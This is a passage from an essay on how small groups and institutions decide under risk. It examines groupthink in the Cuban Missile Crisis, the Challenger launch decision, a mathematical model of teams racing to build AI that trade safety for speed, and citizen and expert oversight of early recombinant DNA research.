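| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, opposed the plan in a memo but raised only "a few timid questions" in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held widely different assumptions about the plan |
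| Members who shield the leader from bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, and Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials |

Janis believed that Kennedy then changed how his advisers worked, and that this prevented a second failure. He based nine recommendations partly on the missile crisis and partly on the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the war:

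- Ask every member to act as a critic, and have the leader accept criticism too.
- Have leaders keep their own preferences to themselves at the start.
- Set up several outside groups to study the same question under different leaders.
- Have members discuss the issue with trusted colleagues in their own departments.
- Invite outside experts to challenge the core members.
- Appoint a devil's advocate at each meeting that evaluates alternatives.
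- Spend a whole session, if necessary, on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
- Split into subgroups from time to time, then meet again to settle the differences.
- Hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before the final choice.

Meeker's notes support part of this account. The advisers did split into subgroups, and Bundy's second thoughts on 19 October had much the effect of a second-chance meeting. Nicholas Katzenbach, Robert Kennedy's deputy, was to visit the air-strike group and possibly serve as its devil's advocate. But he may not have felt entirely independent, since Robert Kennedy had told him half-jokingly, "Remember now, you're working for me." Janis admitted that his methods had drawbacks, since long debates take time that a crisis may not allow and outside groups make leaks more likely.

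His comparison does not isolate the effect of procedure. He wrote that the two groups had essentially the same members, but only five of the seven men he names from the Bay of Pigs meetings were regular members of ExComm. The other two were Schlesinger and Allen Dulles. Dulles had run the CIA when it proposed and promoted the failed invasion, and he was gone by the 1962 crisis. Kennedy had also learned to distrust confident military forecasts. Either change might have improved the decision without any new procedure.

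The theory rests on few cases, and Janis knew how each had turned out before he looked for symptoms. According to Western Oregon University, he called his remedies "prescriptive hypotheses" because he had no research to show that they worked. Beckner, in *Decision-Making during Crisis*, looked for signs of groupthink in the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Vietnam. Hindsight can affect this kind of test too, because a researcher who knows that a plan failed may read an ordinary silence as self-censorship. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes a "runaway norm", a standard of behaviour that escalates within a group, as a different mechanism for the Bay of Pigs and President Nixon's Watergate scandal.

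Janis's theory also has a problem. He says that closeness makes group members feel freer to disagree, because they fear rejection less, but also makes them less inclined to do so. Both may be true, but then closeness alone does not predict how a group will behave. His procedures still seem sensible, but the missile crisis isn't strong evidence that they work.

### What the tapes show

Kennedy recorded many of the meetings, and almost nobody else in the room knew. The historian Sheldon Stern, who worked at the Kennedy library, first heard the tapes in the early 1980s, about a decade after Janis developed his theory. In History News Network's *When John Kennedy Stood Alone and Saved Us from Catastrophe*, he says he had expected a hard Cold Warrior and was surprised by Kennedy's caution. The president refused to seize a Soviet ship that had turned back, to fly night patrols with flares, or to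 attack anti-aircraft sites immediately if they shot down an American plane.

The tapes also undermine Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, the source of the popular story that he led the opposition to an attack. On the first day he said that bombing would kill "an awful lot of people". History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* explains that he was arguing that bombing was too weak a response and that the United States should invade.

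Stern may overstate McNamara's support for an invasion when he says McNamara kept calling for a full one after 18 October. In the written records of 19 and 20 October, McNamara argues for the blockade and says that America would have to give something up in return. He was more warlike later, and on the evening of 27 October he wanted to "escalate".

That day, 27 October, is the hardest for defenders of small groups to explain. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had publicly offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Stern reports that ExComm was essentially unanimous in advising against the trade. Kennedy thought the alternative was an invasion within a day or so, and that everyone would later wish they had accepted the offer. He overruled the group. His brother secretly told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the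 Jupiters would be removed, and the president hid the deal from most of ExComm.

The full committee met again at nine that evening, after Robert Kennedy's talk with Dobrynin. Most of those present did not know that the president had already offered a trade. The Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962) records that he read out a message about the difficulty any trade would cause for the NATO alliance.

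The first week is therefore decent evidence for careful discussion among a few people, but the second is evidence for Kennedy's judgment, because a president who followed his advisers would have refused the trade. Nobody in the group could have stopped him if he had chosen to invade, so a system that depends on one cautious leader gives little protection when the leader is reckless.

### What Washington did not know

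McNamara told the meeting on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but the true number was several times higher. McCone admitted he did not know whether any nuclear warheads had arrived. Warheads had been on the island since 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

Some of the warheads were for Lunas, short-range rockets that could have hit an invasion force. American analysts spotted the rockets on 25 October, but the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that policymakers only learned in 1992 that the rockets' nuclear warheads were also in Cuba. An invasion would therefore have been much more dangerous than those who recommended it thought. The blockade was a better choice partly because it did not depend on knowing what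 was in Cuba.

But it had dangers of its own. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines toward Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo, and American ships were trying to force them to the surface. On the night of 27 October, the submarine B-59 surfaced to charge its batteries. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and fired past it. According to National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, called for an emergency dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed the captain, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

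It is uncertain how close B-59 came to firing. The men who said that Savitsky called for the torpedo had not witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had, but his only public account describes what a captain could have done in that position and does not mention his own part. Washington clearly knew nothing of the incident at the time, so even good discussion in the Cabinet Room could not have prevented it. On the same day, American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off over Alaska to protect a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia. The journalist Michael Dobbs concludes that the real danger came from events like these, which neither leader fully controlled.

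### What a good outcome proves

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. In the earlier example of two methods, one leading to disaster once in ten tries and the other once in a hundred, a good outcome is only 1.1 times as likely with the safer method, while a disaster is 10 times as likely with the riskier one. When even a poor method usually avoids disaster, a failure is stronger evidence about the method than a success. This makes Janis's criticism of the Bay of Pigs more convincing than his praise of ExComm.

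A small, secret group also made the decision that caused the crisis, so any case for such groups that relies on the crisis has to include that decision. Khrushchev and a few colleagues sent the missiles in secret, believing palm trees would hide them. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, warned correctly that the trees would not, but the others disregarded him, according to HistoryNet. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* quotes two historians who call the plan "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble".

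Kennedy also misled the public about how the crisis ended. He wanted to protect the NATO alliance and his own reputation, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the missile trade in writing, Robert Kennedy returned the letter, saying that it could harm his political career. The president secretly arranged a magazine attack on Adlai Stevenson, the United Nations ambassador who had recommended the trade, according to Portside (2022). For about 25 years, the dominant story was that toughness alone had made Khrushchev back down, as Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* recounts. Later leaders who studied the outcome were therefore learning from a false account of its causes.

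### Would more people have helped?

When Kennedy briefed the leaders of Congress on 22 October, Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, demanded an invasion. Fulbright agreed and wanted "an all-out one, and as quickly as possible". He had been right about the Bay of Pigs, also as an outsider, but this time his advice was dangerous. A vote in Congress that evening might well have made war more likely.

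This is good evidence against a hasty vote but weaker evidence against wider participation. The senators had just heard the news, while ExComm had started from much the same position and then spent six days on it. Other outsiders were more cautious. Kennedy said a message from Harold Macmillan, Britain's prime minister, contained the best argument for doing nothing, but it arrived only after the decision. Kennedy also thought America's European allies considered the country "slightly demented" about Cuba. Consulting them earlier might have strengthened the case for restraint.

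A public debate in the first week would have warned the Soviets, who could have hidden the missiles or hurried to finish them. Kennedy had a good reason for secrecy until he announced the blockade on 22 October. That reason does not justify American officials concealing the trade for decades, or keeping it from most of ExComm while they were still discussing it.

The deadline was also real, because the Soviets were making more missiles operational each day. A deadline that comes only from a competitor's plans is easier to question.

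Kennedy's government also had far more time to reconsider some of its earlier choices. Stern thinks it helped bring on the crisis through the Bay of Pigs, its secret operations against Castro and its plans to invade Cuba again. Kennedy had also discussed removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey but never ordered it, and the United States went on making them operational. Stern calls this a key reason for Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. The government did not have to decide anything about the Jupiters in 13 days, and a longer, more open debate about them might have made ExComm unnecessary.

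## The Challenger launch and models of technology races

The American space agency NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, in colder conditions than for any earlier shuttle flight. It broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people aboard died. The managers who approved the launch the night before could have waited for warmer weather, because they had only a schedule to keep, whereas Kennedy's advisers had faced a real deadline over Cuba.

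### The night before the launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The company Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep the burning gas inside.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida site would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), they feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal the joints too slowly. The engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

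A teleconference between Utah, Alabama and Florida began at about 8:45 that evening. Boisjoly described the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left soot that was "black just like coal". Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he said he couldn't quantify the danger when the others asked him to. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

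Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Witnesses remembered Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until "next April". Mulloy later said he might have used some of those words. He said his point was that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

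Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, and Thompson sketched the joint again for the executives. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the final decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

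Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. There was too little evidence about cold joints to prove either case, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer.

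### Who did not know

Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, decided not to tell Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about the dispute, although Reinartz's deputy had suggested that he should. He and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. but talked about the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea. Mulloy said he considered the O-rings an issue for his own level of management, which had settled it.

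Four officials told the commission that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch:

- Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA
- Aldrich
- Gene Thomas, the launch director
- Richard Smith, the director of the Kennedy Space Center

Thomas said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. All four had good reason to say so after the accident, but Thomas's answer is believable because he treated written temperature limits as binding, and Thiokol had asked for such a limit. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had invited a safety specialist to the teleconference. NASA did have checks, because several people outside the teleconference had the power to stop the launch, but its managers did not pass on the information that would have triggered those checks.

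### The temperature data

During the teleconference the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage. Those flights had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, the Rogers Commission's count shows O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above.

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is

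(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results. Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the flight record and also found a strong effect of temperature.

The design expert Edward Tufte blamed the engineers, who in his view had the information they needed but displayed it badly. *Representation and Misrepresentation* accuses him of condemning them before he was sure of his facts. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever carefully analyzed the effect of temperature, so the engineers had to make their case in one evening with whatever they had. A good graph would have shown them that O-ring damage became more common as the temperature fell, but not how likely disaster was at 31°F (−1°C), which was 22°F colder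 than any O-ring had been in flight.

### The managers' numbers and the engineers'

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman wrote that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

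He found a similar spread for the three main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines fail on a mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The two lowest figures came from those selling the engines and those responsible for the programme. That doesn't prove bias, but the managers had no better data than the engineers who reported to them. The solid boosters' failure rate could be estimated from earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. A NASA safety officer thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Managers replied that such figures did not apply to a crewed vehicle, whose chance of success was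 "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger were too few to show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate of the risk was right. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%, only about 1.3 times as high. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million.

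### Schedule pressure or gradual acceptance?

Many people blame NASA's flight schedule for the decision to launch Challenger. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA was planning in 1985 to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, even though the nine flights it made in 1985 had strained its resources. The commission said the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space put "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often.

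The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had come to accept the warning signs in small steps, each of which looked reasonable at the time. She called this the normalization of deviance.

The history of the O-rings fits her account well. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and a Marshall engineer called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned part of an O-ring, although the designers had expected no gas to touch it. NASA kept flying, and managers began to work out how much damage a ring could survive. They treated the gap between that and the damage they expected as a safety margin. At one stage they expected erosion of at most 0.090 inches and knew that a ring could still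 seal with 0.095 inches gone, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal. Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal block on further flights until someone had dealt with the problem, but then waived it for six flights in a row.

Feynman thought the managers misused the idea of a safety factor. When erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed, they claimed a safety factor of three. But if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

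These two explanations predict different things. If the schedule was the main cause, managers would have cut corners mostly when they were running late, known they were taking a bigger risk, and become careful again when the schedule eased. If gradual acceptance was the main cause, standards would have slipped even without a deadline, the engineers would have shared the managers' relaxed view of the risk, and the paperwork would have openly described the damage as acceptable.

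Much of the evidence supports Vaughan. NASA had called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to delay when a written rule required it. Thiokol's engineers had agreed to keep flying with damaged rings, and a briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 described the damage in detail but concluded that it was safe to continue. Feynman found the same pattern with the main engines. Engineers had originally wanted sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the time they would certify. NASA eventually certified some turbine blades for 1,375 seconds, even though inspectors had found cracks by that point, and stopped counting a crack as a failure.

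But gradual acceptance does not explain why four executives overruled their own engineers in half an hour, because the engineers had accepted burnt rings but not a launch at 26°F. Pressure from Marshall and Thiokol's wish to please it explain the decision better. In December 1985 Thiokol had also asked NASA to list the O-ring problem as closed while the company was still trying to fix it. When the commission's chairman asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

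Vaughan treats the two causes as compatible. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, she wrote most of the accident report's chapter on how the agency's history had helped to cause both disasters. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her view that layers of administration had again kept information from the people who needed it, and that economic strain and schedule pressure were still present. Because both causes were at work again, we can't use Columbia to determine which matters more.

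### Time pressure in the laboratory

Experiments give little support to the idea that a deadline by itself makes people reckless. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann found that time pressure did not change how people chose between risky gains but made them more cautious about losses. In *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking* (2017), Michael Kirchler and colleagues found instead that people under time pressure were more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble to avoid a loss.

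The results conflict on losses, which matter most for a launch because a manager may see a delay as a loss. The experiments are also weak evidence about the Challenger managers, because participants had modest sums at stake and only a few seconds to choose. The managers had a whole evening, and unlike the participants, they had a customer to please, a schedule to defend and colleagues listening.

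### A model of a race to build AI

When NASA launched Challenger, no rival was about to launch a shuttle first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine how a rival might add to the risk. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

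Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 ≈ 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety.

The teams stop at s = 0.5, where each expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that cut safety further, to 0.4, would win 59.5% of the time but expect only 0.595 × 0.4 ≈ 0.24. Raising it to 0.6 would also yield about 0.24. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed safe.

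The general rule comes from comparing a small gain with a small cost. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, as it does with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en),

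or complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

This explains three of the model's main results. Enmity raises the risk because hostile teams gain more by beating each other. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through carelessness, while skimping on safety still helps it as much as before. A higher μ lowers the risk because skill then decides the race and skimping on safety helps little.

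Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

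Information about capability increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, a strong team also takes risks if its closest rival is only just behind. But if teams already know their own capability, making every team's capability public can lower the risk, as it does at an enmity of 0.5.

Extra teams can even lower the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

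### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In the LessWrong forum discussion *AI arms race*, a reader objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. The objection is fair for the extreme results, such as five teams taking almost no precautions. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a system can work well enough to sell and still, like the shuttle, be dangerous in unusual conditions.

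The race also happens only once, as does each team's choice of safety level. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, instead models teams that develop AI over many rounds, may suffer setbacks and may face punishment for unsafe behaviour. When a team can win quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, much as in the earlier model. But a team's interests conflict with society's only under some conditions. In a long race, some of these conflicts call for encouraging more risk, so strict rules for every race could do harm.

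Neither model has been tested on real AI companies, and nobody knows the value of μ or e for any of them, so the direction of the effects is more useful than the percentages.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, which is an argument for concentrating decisions in fewer hands. In their model, a single team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it gains nothing from speed and loses everything in a disaster. The Challenger launch is a reason not to rely on this result. NASA had no rival operating the shuttle, and its managers had strong reasons to avoid an accident, but they misjudged the risk. The model excludes this kind of error because its teams always know exactly how safe they are. In practice, a merger can end the rivalry and still leave no competitor or outsider to point out such a mistake.

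### Racing a rival who is not there

A team may cut corners to beat a rival that doesn't exist. If the team in the two-team example wrongly believes it has an equal competitor, it will choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster.

Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove many of the scientists working on the American one, but in June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme. Its officials doubted that they could finish a bomb in time, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Americans had only recently begun in earnest. As Ord recounts, their project had spent years in an underfunded committee, whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The United States spent more than 100 times as much in the last three years of the project as in the first three, mostly after the German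 effort had stopped being a serious threat.

In the late 1950s the Americans again overestimated a rival, this time in long-range missiles. The Soviets tested one successfully in August 1957, 15 months before the Americans did, and launched the first satellite that October. American officials believed Khrushchev's boast that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages", and came to fear a "missile gap". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the air force, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* that intelligence agencies expected several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about 40.

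In their defence, the people who raced could not have known this at the start. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Germany committed to the research before Britain did. If Hitler had got the bomb first, the results could have been catastrophic, so even a modest chance of it justified a large effort. There was also some evidence for the missile gap, since the Soviets had shown that they could build the weapon and could probably have built many more. Assuming a rival is slow can also be a mistake. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb earlier than Los Alamos expected, and their hydrogen bomb programme was real.

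That is a good defence of starting to race, but a weaker defence of continuing without checking the rival's progress. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then the Manhattan Project had its factories, staff and momentum, and most of the scientists stayed. The United States later expanded its missile force for several years on wrong estimates that few people outside the intelligence agencies could examine. Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND worked from the same figures.

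These cases also show a limit to Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. In their model, everyone knows they are in a race, and learning how strong the others are usually makes the race more dangerous. In 1942 and 1958, the Americans needed to know whether the other side was racing at all, and an accurate answer would have weakened the case for hurrying.

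## Expert committees and a citizens' board on genetic engineering and altered flu viruses

In July 1974 a small committee of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments on genes. The scientists stopped, even though laboratories in several countries were competing in the field and none of the feared accidents had happened. Seven months later about 150 of them met in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

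### The moratorium of 1974

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the worry about genetic engineering to one experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, phoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that part of the work.

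The next year, researchers in California found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Biologists could now splice foreign genes into bacteria, which copied the genes every time they divided.

Scientists who heard about the method at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, and he chose its other members. The committee called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety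 rules, and proposed an international meeting.

### Who went to Asilomar, and what they left out

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had the final say on the invitations. About 90 participants were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Nearly all were leading molecular biologists, though a few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

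The experts specialized in genes, but the main question was whether altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could start an epidemic. They admitted rather sheepishly that they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the meeting also lacked ecologists.

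The organisers kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says the participants met to review scientific progress and discuss how to deal with biological hazards. On the third day they received an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public should take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

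Dissent had some effect. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, refused to sign his panel's report because he wanted scientists to wait for safer carriers before putting genes from animal viruses into other organisms. A day later the panel endorsed "biological containment", which meant using weakened bacteria or viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, and all eight members signed. In the evening the lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident and predicted that the government would intervene. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

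The organising committee wrote its proposed statement overnight, and the participants had one morning to discuss it. The statement allowed most experiments to resume under precautions that depended on the estimated hazard, but the most dangerous would have to wait. Only four or five people voted against it. One was Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, who said he could not support wording he had not seen. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories.

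### How the risk estimates have held up

The scientists at Asilomar overestimated the danger. Much of their fear concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that it was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria, and one panel's report included related calculations, but the scientists had too little time to absorb them. A second meeting, at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978.

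Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during most of this period, argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of disasters. That is fair to the people who made the decision, since they could not have known the outcome, but later evidence is the only way to check their estimates. While the strict rules applied, the absence of disasters could have meant either that the experiments were harmless or that the precautions worked. The record after 1978 is more informative, because laboratories did similar experiments with fewer precautions and the feared diseases still did not appear.

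Caution halted the scientists' experiments for some months and inconvenienced them for several years. If they had underestimated the danger instead, they could not have recalled an escaped organism. A group can therefore get the probability wrong and still make a sensible decision, provided it keeps checking its estimate and relaxes the rules when the evidence changes.

### Residents judge the same research

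The public took part anyway in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a laboratory rated P3, the second-strictest of four grades of physical containment. After two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

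In a City of Cambridge (1976) letter, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained that he wanted the members to be residents who could put public safety first. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not taken a side.

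The board had eight members by the time it reported:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who chaired it
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- John Brusch, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
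- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University who later wrote a history of the controversy

Several of the board members knew something about health care, but none was a molecular biologist, and they were not a random sample of the city. They studied the NIH's new guidelines and material from both sides. They could hire consultants and ask the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans. *Biotechnology Facility Approval at the Local Level* (1990) describes their hearings as lengthy. They reported in January 1977, five months after Sullivan appointed them, while the scientists at Asilomar had three and a half days.

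The board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important was that all P3 experiments use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this precaution strict enough for P4 experiments and doubted that other NIH-funded sites required it. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments into P3 laboratories, and that the precaution caused researchers little trouble.

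George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and for its "sober judgement". Meselson was also impressed. Approval from both camps is good evidence that the board understood the dispute and treated each side fairly, but weaker evidence that it assessed the danger correctly, because Wald and Meselson disagreed about the danger.

The residents mostly relied on experts for the factual question. They started from the NIH guidelines, and the rule about weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. So they inherited the experts' overestimate of the risk and added a little to it. They contributed by asking whether the safeguards would work in practice and how much extra precaution their neighbours deserved. The case shows that lay people can do this well if they have months to study and can question specialists. But it was one board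 with hand-picked members, including a doctor, so it is weak evidence of how a typical group of residents would perform.

### What a city could stop

The council unanimously adopted the board's recommendations on 7 February 1977, after rejecting a complete ban proposed by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city. This closed a gap in the national rules, which, according to The Press' *One city's concern* (1977), did not cover private industry at the time. The ordinance also created a five-member committee to oversee the research. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond the NIH in requiring safety training for laboratory workers and seats for technicians on the universities' own safety committees.

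The council had real power over research, but only within Cambridge. Its moratorium, with extensions, lasted about seven months. Harvard lost little because its laboratory was not finished, but MIT had P3 laboratories ready to use. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Barbara Ackerman, a councillor who supported the research, said scientists barred from their laboratories would carry on in basements in Belmont, a nearby town. An AI company could avoid a local ban even more easily by renting computers elsewhere.
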